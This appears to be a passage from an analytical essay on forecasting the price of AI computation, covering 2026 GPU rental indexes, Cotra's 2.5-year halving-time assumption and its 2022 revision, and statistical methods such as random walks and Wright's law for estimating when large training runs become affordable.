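- **Ornn's index** uses only completed transactions, as Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, explains. It follows spot prices, the prices for immediate short-term rental.
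- **S&P's Platts assessments**, launched on 1 December 2026, give daily on-demand and interruptible prices for four Nvidia chips, according to 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*. An interruptible rental is one the cloud company can cut off.

The choice of index can change the direction of the trend. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' composite fell by 1% while its one-year contract index rose by 38%. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies rarely change their on-demand prices, waiting until nearly all their chips are rented or too many are idle and then changing the price in one jump. In a shortage, customers may also be unable to rent a chip at the advertised price. The composite may lag further because it rejects implausibly large jumps and phases in new survey results gradually.

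Measures of H100 rental prices can differ widely even on the same day. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two from mid-October. Completed rentals from specialist GPU clouds averaged $2.74 an hour, and 36 advertised rates had a median of $3.53.

Crosley reports that Silicon Data's index fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. But according to AI CERTs, the company revised its past values in December 2025, so joining those older readings to newer ones could mislead a forecaster.

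### How much computation a rented dollar buys

At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour and a B200 performs 3.2 × 10¹⁸. The table's earlier B200 price is from March 2026, before most of the rise.

| Chip | Date | Type of price | Rent per hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | October 2025 | one-year contract | $1.70 | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100 | March 2026 | one-year contract | $2.35 | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ |
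| H100 | October 2025 | on demand, middle of range | $2.60 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100 | October 2026 | completed rentals | $2.74 | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100 | October 2026 | advertised, on demand | $3.53 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200 | March 2026 | completed rentals | $2.31 | 13.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200 | November 2026 | implied market price | $9.52 | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |

Computation became more expensive to rent on both chips. On an H100 rented on demand, it cost between 5% and 36% more in October 2026 than a year earlier, depending on which October 2026 price is used. On a B200, it cost about four times as much in November 2026 as in March. Someone who rented H100s on demand in October 2025 and switched to B200s in November 2026 paid about 70% more for the same computation, even though the B200 is more than twice as fast.

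The fourfold rise for the B200 probably overstates what most renters experienced. By the estimate above, a rent of $2.31 an hour would not have covered the cost of a new Blackwell system. That price was also hard to find, since SemiAnalysis reported around then that customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible B200s.

The B200 rented for about 3.5 times as much in November as the H100 did in October, though it is only 2.2 times as fast. Some of this gap between rent and speed must come from the indexes, because the H200 rented for more than twice as much as the H100 and has the same peak speed. But renters also pay for memory and fast links between chips, which matter most for running large models. SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still offer the best value for training. A forecaster interested in training runs should therefore be careful with rents that customers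 running models have bid up.

The price of using AI models is also a poor measure of the price of computation. GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, fell sharply (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A temporary shortage or a lasting change

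Demand may have outrun supply only temporarily in 2026, leaving the long-run trend intact. The H100 market had already gone through such a cycle, since its composite price fell by 57% in the two years after late 2023. High rents attract more supply, and JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. FutureSearch expected newer chips to push down the H200's rent, though it expected occasional spikes in demand to work against this. The low price of five-year contracts suggests that owners don't count on today's short-term rents lasting.

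The other explanation is that an hour of computation is now worth more, or costs more to provide. SemiAnalysis argued in spring 2026 that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. Some renters were extending H100 contracts for four years. Costs had also risen, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Prices to Rise 17%, Starcloud CEO on Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reported a further increase in August.

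The evidence on demand has since weakened. According to Phillips, the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending the fastest. Higher costs explain only a small part of the rise in rents. If server prices rose by 17% and owners borrowed at 15% instead of 7%, the B300's hourly cost would rise from $3.07 to about $4.10, but its rent in late November was $10.85. Most of the difference looks like a scarcity premium, which new supply can remove. The increase in cost may last, but at a halving time of 2.5 years it would cancel only about one year of progress.

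A halving time fitted over many years responds differently to temporary and lasting price rises. Suppose the price of computation halves every 2.5 years for ten years, except that the final price is twice what the trend predicts. A line fitted to the eleven yearly prices gives a halving time of 2.8 years. At that point nobody can tell from the prices alone whether the rise will last.

Ten years later, if the doubling lasted only one year, a line through all twenty-one prices again gives a halving time of 2.5 years. If the doubling was permanent but the price kept halving every 2.5 years afterwards, the line gives 3.0 years, which is too slow for the future because the jump happened only once. The forecaster should instead keep the 2.5-year halving time and start from the higher price, which delays the date when any given training run becomes affordable by 2.5 years. A longer halving time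 is correct only if costs keep rising year after year, as they might if wafers and memory keep getting more expensive.

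## How the two-and-a-half-year halving time was chosen

Cotra forecast the price of computation with three numbers: a starting level of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, a halving time of 2.5 years, and a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar quoted Cotra's explanations of these numbers and compared the numbers with predictions from a forecasting tournament.

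Hardware prices were a small part of the biological anchors report, which runs to more than 200 pages. Most of it estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. The answer spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a critique of the report. To turn this range into dates, Cotra forecast three trends from 2025 onwards:

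- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years, until it approaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Algorithmic progress halves the computation a model needs every two to three years.

In the early years, falling hardware prices therefore supply about 30% of the combined growth, measured in doublings per year.

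### The starting level

Cotra explained in 2022 that she had started from the rent of Nvidia's V100, which was about $1 an hour, and a utilisation of one third. The V100 has a peak speed of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so an hour's rent buys:

1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 1/3 × 3,600 seconds / $1 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

Cotra used the round figure of 10¹⁷ for 2020. The price halves twice in the five years to 2025, which gives 4 × 10¹⁷. Rounding 1.4 × 10¹⁷ down to 10¹⁷ is equivalent to losing about 1.3 years of progress at her rate.

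The forecast starts in 2025 because of spending, not hardware. Cotra expected developers to scale up their training runs very quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary she commented on before publication.

### Choosing between two trends

For the rate, Cotra had to choose between a long, fast trend and a short, slow one. Her argument had three steps.

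She began with the slow trend from 2008 to 2018. Other things being equal, she thought it was probably more informative than older data because it was more recent and "fairly likely to reflect diminishing returns" in chip manufacturing. This trend alone would have implied a halving time of about 3.5 years.

But she needed a forecast to 2100, and the slow trend covered only ten years. She did not think it made sense to extend that trend over a period several times as long. The older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change in the underlying technology, such as the change from vacuum tubes to transistors.

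Third, a technical adviser told Cotra that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, was much more powerful than the V100 it replaced. She thought this could fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years. She settled on 2.5 years, which she later described as slightly faster than the trend from 2010 to 2018 and slightly slower than Moore's law.

The second step is the most debatable. Nordhaus's data support it up to a point, since the slow decade before 1985 gave way to the fastest progress on record. But if the recent slowdown comes from diminishing returns in silicon chips, as Cotra suspected, rather than a run of bad years, it should continue for as long as computers use silicon. The older trend would then mainly be evidence about how soon something will replace silicon. A forecaster would expect slow progress first and possibly faster progress later, and a single halving time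 of 2.5 years averages the two.

How optimistic that average is depends on which long-run series represents the older trend. The price of computation in general has halved about every 1.5 years since 1945. If that is the older trend, a halving time of 2.5 years gives it a weight of 30% and the slow decade 70%, measured in doublings per year. But Sandberg and Bostrom's long-run halving time for floating-point arithmetic is 2.3 years. The 2.5-year figure is close to that, so using their series gives the slow decade a weight of only about a quarter.

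The A100 is weak evidence for any particular rate. Cotra later estimated that it offered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100. Nvidia released the two chips about three years apart, so the implied halving time is between 1.9 and 3 years. A single generation can also be unusually good or bad. A forecast based on the change from the A100 to the H100 would have used a much slower rate.

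### Checking the rate against engineering forecasts

Cotra also made a bottom-up estimate of how much silicon chips could reduce the price of computation. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her estimate as a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years, made up of five factors. The table splits the largest, a sixfold improvement from designing chips for deep learning, into its two parts.

| Source of improvement | Factor | Doublings |
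|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 | 1.6 |
| Less costly communication within and between chips | 3 | 1.6 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 2 | 1.0 |
| Research costs spread over more years of sales | 2 | 1.0 |
| Chips stay in use for longer | 2 | 1.0 |
| Economies of scale and further optimisation | 2 | 1.0 |
| All together | 144 | 7.2 |

Just over seven doublings in 20 years is a halving time of 2.8 years. Over the same period, computation would become 256 times cheaper with a halving time of 2.5 years and about 52 times cheaper with one of 3.5 years. The estimate therefore supports a slightly slower rate than the one Cotra chose.

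Cotra expected a factor of three from traditional Moore's law. This is a low figure, which on its own would halve the price only every 12.6 years. Epoch AI compares it with Veedrac's much higher estimate for transistor density, but the two are compatible if rising wafer prices cancel most of the gain in density.

Cotra estimated that moving data between a chip's arithmetic circuits, its memory and other chips accounted for about 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised her, understood that designers were already increasing arithmetic relative to communication. Placing memory closer to the circuits that use it could continue this trend. Cotra thought this could bring the cost of communication closer to that of arithmetic and cut the overall cost of chips to about a third.

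That seems slightly too high. Suppose communication costs $75 and arithmetic $25. If the cost of communication falls to $25, the total halves. To cut the total to a third, communication would have to cost only about $8. If communication starts at 70% to 80% of the total, making the two costs equal cuts the total by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5.

**Number format.** Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, but only once for each step.

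If progress slows, manufacturers can recover their research costs over more years of sales, and competition should then push the price down. Without competition, the manufacturer could keep the saving as profit.

Owners replace chips when newer ones offer much better value, so when chips improve slowly, owners can keep them longer and spread the purchase price over more computation. Using a chip for four years instead of two doubles the FLOP per dollar, even at the same price and speed. A series of FLOP/s per dollar would not show this gain.

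The last factor, scale, combines larger production volumes, more specialised designs and more intense optimisation. Cotra expected these to reduce the cost of owning a GPU relative to the cost of the electricity it uses. The cost of electricity eventually limits these savings, since even a free chip would need power.

The last three factors together make chips eight times cheaper to own, but they don't necessarily make computation eight times cheaper. Chips and servers account for $1.89 of the estimated $3.07 hourly cost of Nvidia's B300 in 2026. If that part fell to an eighth and the cost of buildings, networks and electricity stayed the same, the total would fall to about $1.42, making computation only 2.2 times cheaper. For computation to become eight times cheaper, the rest of the data centre would have to become cheaper too.

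The 144-fold improvement would also come unevenly. Cotra expected the sixfold gain from specialised designs within five to ten years, and described it as a one-time improvement. If that gain takes ten years and the remaining 24-fold gain is spread evenly over twenty, the price halves every 2.0 years in the first decade and every 4.4 years in the second. So the estimate supports an average halving time of about 2.8 years to 2040, but gives no reason to expect that rate to continue afterwards.

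### The ceiling

Cotra modeled the logarithm of FLOP per dollar with a logistic curve, so the 2.5-year halving time does not hold all the way to 2100. The curve rises at a steady rate at first and flattens as it approaches a maximum, which she set at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, about six orders of magnitude above the 2025 level. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that FLOP per dollar grew by twice as many orders of magnitude in the 60 years before 2020.

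The halving time of 2.5 years describes only the earlier decades of Cotra's forecast, because the ceiling slows the later fall in price. Raising the computation a dollar buys from 4 × 10¹⁷ to the ceiling of 10²⁴ takes 21 doublings. Over the 75 years from 2025 to 2100, that is an average halving time of at least 3.5 years, the same as the slow trend that Cotra was reluctant to extend. Without the flattening, computation per dollar would reach the ceiling around 2078 and be about 400 times higher than the ceiling by 2100.

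She expected a plateau because the improvements she could foresee in silicon chips would run out. A 144-fold gain from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 leads to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, but the ceiling is about 10²⁴, roughly 70,000 times higher. Epoch AI's model of physical limits, which leaves out Tensor Cores, implies 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar for a $1,000 GPU. The ceiling is 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than that.

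Most of the progress between 2040 and the ceiling therefore has no identified source. Cotra was open about this. She thought there was a substantial chance of improvements to silicon that nobody had yet foreseen, and of a move to a different kind of hardware. She wrote that she "would bet" on FLOP per dollar eventually passing the plateau, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. She named four technologies:

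- **Optical computing** uses light instead of electric current for some of the calculation. Cotra considered this the nearest prospect, because companies were already working on it.
- **Three-dimensional circuits** stack transistors in many layers, which shortens the distance that data has to travel. Removing heat from the inner layers is difficult.
- **Reversible computing** avoids erasing information, so the Landauer limit on energy use does not apply to it.
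- **Quantum computing** uses quantum states to represent many possibilities at once. It offers large gains on certain problems, and it is unclear whether training AI models is one of them.

The forecast of hardware prices has no separate term for any new technology, but Cotra discusses new technologies such as optical computing, and the ceiling is hard to justify unless at least one of them succeeds. Epoch AI lists as a possible objection that the report ignores such technologies, but for hardware prices this seems mistaken.

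### How confident Cotra was

Cotra warned that the estimates in her hardware forecast were "unusually unstable" and expected that a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind. She considered the forecast most plausible until about 2040 and "likely incorrect" after that.

Cotra also wrote that, of all the numbers in the report, these were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". The semiconductor industry publishes detailed forecasts that could have helped her improve them, but she had not read those forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts on the question. The computation needed to train a transformative model was far more uncertain, though nobody could easily have improved on that estimate.

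Despite these warnings, the model uses a single price of computation for each year rather than a range. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects to this and also calls the 2.5-year halving time too optimistic.

Leaving out the range is a fairly small problem for the near future. Starting from the same price in 2025, halving times of 2 and 3.5 years lead to prices that differ by a factor of about nine by 2040. That is less than one order of magnitude, while the distribution for the computation required covers more than 20. But after 50 years the factor is about 1,700, so the model's prices for the second half of the century seem more precise than they are.

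### The 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra concluded that her starting level had been almost ten times too low. Hadshar quotes her three reasons:

| Correction | Assumption in 2020 | Revised view | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference chip | V100 | A100, two to three times as powerful per dollar | 2.5 |
| Price paid | public rent of about $1 an hour | large companies pay two to three times less | 2.5 |
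| Utilisation | about one third | about one half | 1.5 |

Together, these corrections multiply the figures for FLOP per dollar by 9.4. The 2020 figure rises from 10¹⁷ to just under 10¹⁸, and the 2025 figure from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸.

Cotra left the halving time at 2.5 years. She had not looked into it closely, but she understood that prices had fallen at roughly that rate. She also thought that profitable AI products might attract more investment into hardware research and make progress faster than her model assumed, but she did not quantify this.

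The three corrections differ in kind. The discount for large companies fixes a plain error in the original price, because the companies that could afford the largest training runs never paid the public rental price. The discount is not evidence of how quickly prices fall.

The change of chip partly reflects a change of date. Cotra said the V100 was a better guide to 2018 or 2019 than to 2020. If the original figure is dated to 2018, two years of progress at her own rate would have raised it by a factor of 1.7, leaving only a factor of about 1.4 unexpected.

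Higher utilisation was real progress, since engineers had learned to keep chips busier. Cotra treated it as a one-time gain, which seems right because utilisation can't exceed 100%. Once it reaches 50%, it can double at most once more.

### Errors of level and errors of rate

Ignoring the ceiling, Cotra's forecast has the form:

FLOP per dollar in year *t* = *A* × 2^((*t* − 2020)/*T*)

Here *A* is the level in 2020 and *T* is the halving time. An error in *A* makes the forecast wrong by the same factor in every year, while an error in *T* makes no difference in 2020 but matters more each year after.

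The table compares the error that Cotra corrected in 2022 with the error she would have made if the true halving time were 3.5 years instead of 2.5. The first error makes the forecast of FLOP per dollar too low, and the second makes it too high.

| Year | Forecast too low because of the starting level | Forecast too high because of the halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.4× | 1.5× |
| 2030 | 9.4× | 2.2× |
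| 2040 | 9.4× | 4.9× |
| 2050 | 9.4× | 11× |
| 2070 | 9.4× | 52× |

The forecast error from the halving time takes 28 years to grow as large as the error from the level. Choosing the right reference chip and price therefore matters more for a forecast of the 2020s or 2030s than choosing between halving times of 2.5 and 3.5 years. The halving time becomes the more important choice in forecasts for the second half of the century.

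An error in the price level also shifts dates by the same number of years for a small training run as for a huge one. The revision's factor of 9.4 is 3.2 doublings, so with a halving time of 2.5 years and a constant budget, any given amount of computation becomes affordable about eight years earlier.

Confusing the two kinds of error can produce a badly wrong rate. Comparing Cotra's original figure for 2020 with her revised figure for 2025 gives a 38-fold improvement in five years, which implies a halving time of just under one year. But three fifths of the doublings in that improvement come from correcting the starting level. To measure the rate, a forecaster has to use the same kind of price, the same utilisation and equally new chips at both ends of the period.

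## Other ways to choose a rate, and how uncertain any rate is

Cotra set her halving time by judgement, weighing a short, slow trend against a long, fast one. Researchers have also tested formal methods on the price histories of many technologies. These methods don't give a single rate for computation, but one of them shows how far off a forecast is likely to be.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a price as a random walk with drift:

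y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the price in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change in y, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. A halving time of 2.5 years corresponds to a drift of −0.277.

In a random walk with drift, shocks are permanent because each year's price starts from wherever the previous year's ended. Someone who fits a straight line through past prices instead expects an unusually high price to fall back to the line. The estimate of the random walk's drift depends only on the first and last prices in the record.

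A forecast can go wrong because the estimated drift is wrong or because new shocks accumulate. For a forecast t years ahead from m years of data, the variance of the error is:

K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the drift. For a 20-year forecast, ten years of data give 20 + 40 = 60, and fifty years give 20 + 8 = 28. With ten years of data, two thirds of the variance comes from not knowing the drift.

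Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly all horizons.

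The table applies this to a 20-year forecast with a halving time of 2.5 years. Faster-improving technologies have noisier prices. Farmer and Lafond fitted a relationship between drift and noise, which gives K = 0.23 for this drift, close to the 0.24 they measured for transistors. The errors are one standard deviation, so the price should be within them about two thirds of the time.

| Years of data | Variance, in units of K² | Error, independent shocks | Error, correlated shocks | Equivalent halving times, correlated shocks |
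|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 6.0× | 11× | 1.7 to 4.4 years |
| 50 | 28 | 3.4× | 5.3× | 1.9 to 3.6 years |

This supports Cotra's reluctance to extend a ten-year trend to 2100. It also makes the slow decade before 2018 look less informative. With correlated shocks, a halving time of 3.5 years measured over ten years is only about one standard deviation from a true halving time of 2.5 years, so the decade could have been slow by chance.

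All of this assumes that the true drift never changes. If diminishing returns have permanently slowed progress, prices from the 1980s make a forecast worse. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the record to 16 years, which favours long records in general. But they note that computing has sped up over the very long run, and suggest that a constant rate may be reasonable only for spans of 50 years or less.

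The test probably also overstates the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. A forecaster can't make that selection in advance, and the main worry is that a technology will stop improving. Even among the remaining 53, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead.

### Wright's law

A trend in time assumes that prices fall at the same rate however many chips the industry makes. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, relates cost to experience instead:

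cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the total number of units ever produced, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six such laws on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and a plain exponential trend did almost as well. Nordhaus's law, which combined time and production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

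The two best laws, Wright's and Moore's, perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative output grows by a steady percentage each year, Wright's law also predicts a steady yearly percentage fall in cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging their forecasts does little to reduce the error.

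They disagree when output growth changes, as it probably will for AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative output grows at the same rate and performance per dollar grows 49% a year, then w is 0.44, and each doubling of output cuts the price of computation by 26%. The table shows the halving time if output growth slows and w stays the same.

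| Yearly growth in cumulative output | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.7 |
| 2× | 2.3 |
| 1.5× | 3.9 |
| 1.25× | 7.1 |

Output can't grow 2.5-fold a year for decades, because chip factories and electricity would run out. On this view, the fast progress of 2023–2025 partly results from the AI boom, and a forecaster who extends it to 2040 also assumes that the boom will last until then.

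Recent data give little support to Wright's law over short periods, though. In 2023 the quarterly output of AI chips grew about sixfold a year, so under Wright's law performance per dollar should have more than doubled. It barely changed until mid-2024, then rose quickly while output grew more slowly. The savings from experience may reach buyers only when a new generation of chips arrives, or sellers may keep them during a shortage.

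Cheaper chips attract more buyers, so some of the correlation between output and price arises because lower prices raise output. Measuring output in computing power also puts performance on both sides of the equation, since a faster chip counts as more output. Forecasters who use Wright's law have to forecast production too, which may be no easier than forecasting the price directly.

### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

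The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks the halving time is shrinking. According to his figures in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the article. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) proposed a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially.

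The long-run data show acceleration. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six measures of storage, bandwidth and computing speed, and rejected a constant growth rate for all six. They could not tell which accelerating curve was right, because a double exponential, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and two straight trends joined at a break all fitted the past about equally well. These curves gave very different forecasts. The data came from a 2006 collection, so they miss most of the slowdown that followed.

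*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Kurzweil's curve to the present. It argues that halving times of two to three years describe only GPUs. Each computing technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and a successor takes over before the overall trend flattens. The post's fit gives a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, and the doubling time keeps shrinking after that. On this fit, a dollar would buy roughly 1,000 times as much computation by 2030, compared with about 10 times under a plain exponential.

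About half of that period has passed. A plain exponential would give a gain of about 3.2 times by late 2026. The accelerating curve would give at least 14 times, even if its doubling time had stayed at 0.93 years. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.8 times as many bit-operations per dollar as an H100 did in 2023.

Nvidia says that its newer Rubin system trains AI models with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs costs about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent*. If Nvidia's claim holds against the GB300, Rubin does about twice as much training per dollar, or 5.8 times as much as the 2023 H100. This 5.8-fold gain is well above the plain exponential but less than half the gain required to match the accelerating curve.

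Kurzweil's original forecast fares worse. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, and one cent to buy the same around 2037. A constant rate of growth between those dates gives about 10¹⁷ for $1,000 in 2026. A thousand dollars' worth of GB300 performs about 300 times fewer, 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, even counting 4-bit operations. Google's TPU v6e, priced at close to production cost, reaches 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with 8-bit numbers. The main text of Kurzweil's book gives a more cautious forecast, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises as 10¹⁷ for $1,000 in the early 2030s. For that to happen by 2032, prices would have to halve about every eight months from now on.

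*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that, in Kurzweil's own later data, the best hardware of 2023 was already two orders of magnitude below his forecast. The LessWrong post nevertheless counted a $270 AMD graphics card from that year as on trend, at 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000.

The post also claims that anyone who had used a plain exponential for a ten-year forecast in the past century would have been too pessimistic. In Nordhaus's estimates, however, the halving time lengthened in each decade from 1955 to 1985, so forecasters who extended the previous decade's rate would have been too optimistic three times in a row. A former chip designer who commented on the post also saw a slowdown in recent data: successive hundredfold improvements took 6, 9 and 11 years. These figures rely on Wikipedia's list of prices, an earlier version of which AI Impacts had rejected as unreliable.

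A milder version of the curve is easier to defend. In *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), the investor Steve Jurvetson extends Kurzweil's chart by moving from GPUs to chips built for AI and counting 8-bit operations. He finds a 10²¹-fold improvement since the 1890s, or an average halving time of 1.8 years, and expects the trend to continue for another 20 years. His forecast requires new types of chip to take over from old ones, but no further acceleration.

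But his chart shows only the best machines, and the best machine can change for reasons that don't recur, such as a switch to numbers with fewer bits. The last point is a prediction for a chip from the company Mythic that no one had yet bought.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

A supply-side model leaves prices out. It estimates the largest possible training run from the hardware that will exist:

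growth in training computation = growth in speed per area of silicon × growth in the area of AI chips produced × growth in the share used for one run

Suppose that each year chips get 1.35 times as fast per square millimetre, factories make 1.65 times as much AI silicon, and the largest training run uses a share of that silicon 1.5 times as big. Training computation then grows 3.3-fold a year. The share can't exceed 100%, so it must eventually stop growing. If speed per area then grows 1.2-fold a year and production 1.3-fold, training computation grows only 1.56-fold a year.

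This approach avoids the markups and scarcity premiums that distort price series. Rents for the B200, for example, quadrupled in 2026, though the chips' speed did not change. The approach is also a useful check on a price-based forecast. If budgets grow by 10% a year and computation per dollar by 40%, the largest run grows 1.54-fold a year, which agrees with the supply-side figure above. If budgets stayed flat while supply grew 1.56-fold a year, prices would have to fall by 36% a year. Sellers could achieve some of that fall through a one-time cut in their profits.

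The weakness of a supply-side model is that supply depends on money too, so growth in both speed and production should slow if spending on chips levels off. The model also can't show who could afford the run.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, made a calculation of this kind in early 2022. It estimated that about 35 million AI accelerators reached data centres each year. Training computation had been doubling every 3.4 months, and CSET calculated that if this trend continued, by December 2025 training a single model would take every accelerator in every data centre three years. The count of accelerators was crude, since it assumed that data centres' share of Nvidia's revenue equalled their share of its chips. But ten times as many accelerators would delay that point by only a year, so the conclusion that the trend had to break hardly depends on the count.

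### A range in place of one number

CSET's central assumption was that computation per dollar doubles every four years, close to the 4.1 years that experienced forecasters later chose in a tournament. Its range ran from doubling every two years to no improvement.

CSET then asked when a training run on the 3.4-month trend would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. With no improvement in price, this would happen in June 2026. A four-year halving time moved the date to November 2026, and a two-year halving time moved it to May 2027. The choice of halving time hardly affects the date because demand for computation grows so fast on this trend. It matters much more for the cost of a training run of fixed size, because growing demand doesn't offset the fall in price.

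CSET took a reasonable precaution by including flat prices in its range. During the chip shortage of 2021, GPUs were selling for two or three times their retail price. CSET warned that the price of computation might rise if demand outran supply, and the price did rise for renters in 2026.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, one of the researchers behind the 2022 study of 470 GPUs, argues that Cotra's model is overconfident because it treats the halving time as a single fixed value. He would have preferred a probability distribution that changes over time. His own versions of the model used halving times of 2.5, 2.8 and 3 years, because he expected hardware progress to slow.

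In December 2023 Hobbhahn wrote that he had probably been wrong about the slowdown. He had relied on 32-bit speeds, and progress looked faster than Moore's law once he took shorter number formats and Tensor Cores into account. His own estimates illustrate his criticism, because his three halving times were close together, yet within about a year he thought the true rate was probably faster than all of them. A confidence interval around the 32-bit trend would not have accounted for this mistake, which came from his choice of what to measure.

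The table shows what a wider range implies for 2040. It starts from a round 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025, slightly more than an H100 provides over two years at one-third utilisation.

| Halving time (years) | Gain from 2025 to 2040 | FLOP per dollar in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 450× | 4.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 2.5 | 64× | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 | 13× | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The fastest and slowest rates, with halving times of 1.7 and 4 years, give gains that differ by a factor of 34 after 15 years. Farmer and Lafond's method suggests that this range is too narrow. With ten years of data, correlated shocks and a central halving time of 2.5 years, the one-standard-deviation range runs from a 10-fold gain to a 420-fold one, and the 95% range from 1.6-fold to about 2,600-fold. A forecaster who treats 1.7 and 4 years as the outer limits therefore leaves out about a third of the probability.

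When several rates are plausible, it is better to run the model separately for each one and then average the probabilities it gives for each year than to run it once with the average gain. Separate runs make both very early and very late dates more likely, which is the effect Hobbhahn wanted. A model that used the average gain would be too optimistic in most cases. If the three rates in the table are equally likely, the average gain is about 180-fold, nearly three times the gain at the middle rate, because the fastest rate raises the average so much.

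Even then, the forecast's range may be too narrow if the forecaster varies hardware prices and spending independently. If Wright's law is even partly right, a long AI boom would raise budgets and make prices fall faster, and a bust would slow both the growth in budgets and the fall in prices.

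## What the halving time does to the date when a training run becomes affordable

If hardware prices fall more slowly, a developer has to wait longer to afford a given training run, and how much longer depends mostly on how fast its budget is growing. Cotra assumed that prices halve every 2.5 years, while a 2022 forecasting tournament implied 4.1 years. For a run 2,500 times larger than the one she expected developers to afford in 2025, switching to the longer halving time adds less than three years to the wait if budgets double every two years, and 18 years if budgets stay flat.

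### The affordability model

Affordable computation is the budget multiplied by FLOP per dollar, so when both grow at steady rates, their doublings per year add up. If the price of computation halves every *T* years and the budget doubles every *S* years, affordable computation doubles 1/*T* + 1/*S* times a year. Algorithmic progress helps from the other side by reducing the computation a model needs. If that requirement halves every *A* years, the gap between what a developer needs and what it can afford closes at this rate:

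doublings per year = 1/*T* + 1/*S* + 1/*A*

The wait is the size of the gap in doublings, divided by this rate.

Cotra's inputs for 2025 were 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and a budget of $1 billion, which together buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP is 2,500 times the size of the run Cotra's inputs buy, or 11.3 doublings away. The table gives the wait from 2025, leaving out algorithmic progress.

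| Budget | *T* = 1.5 years | *T* = 2.5 years | *T* = 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years from $1 billion | 10 years | 12.5 years | 15 years |
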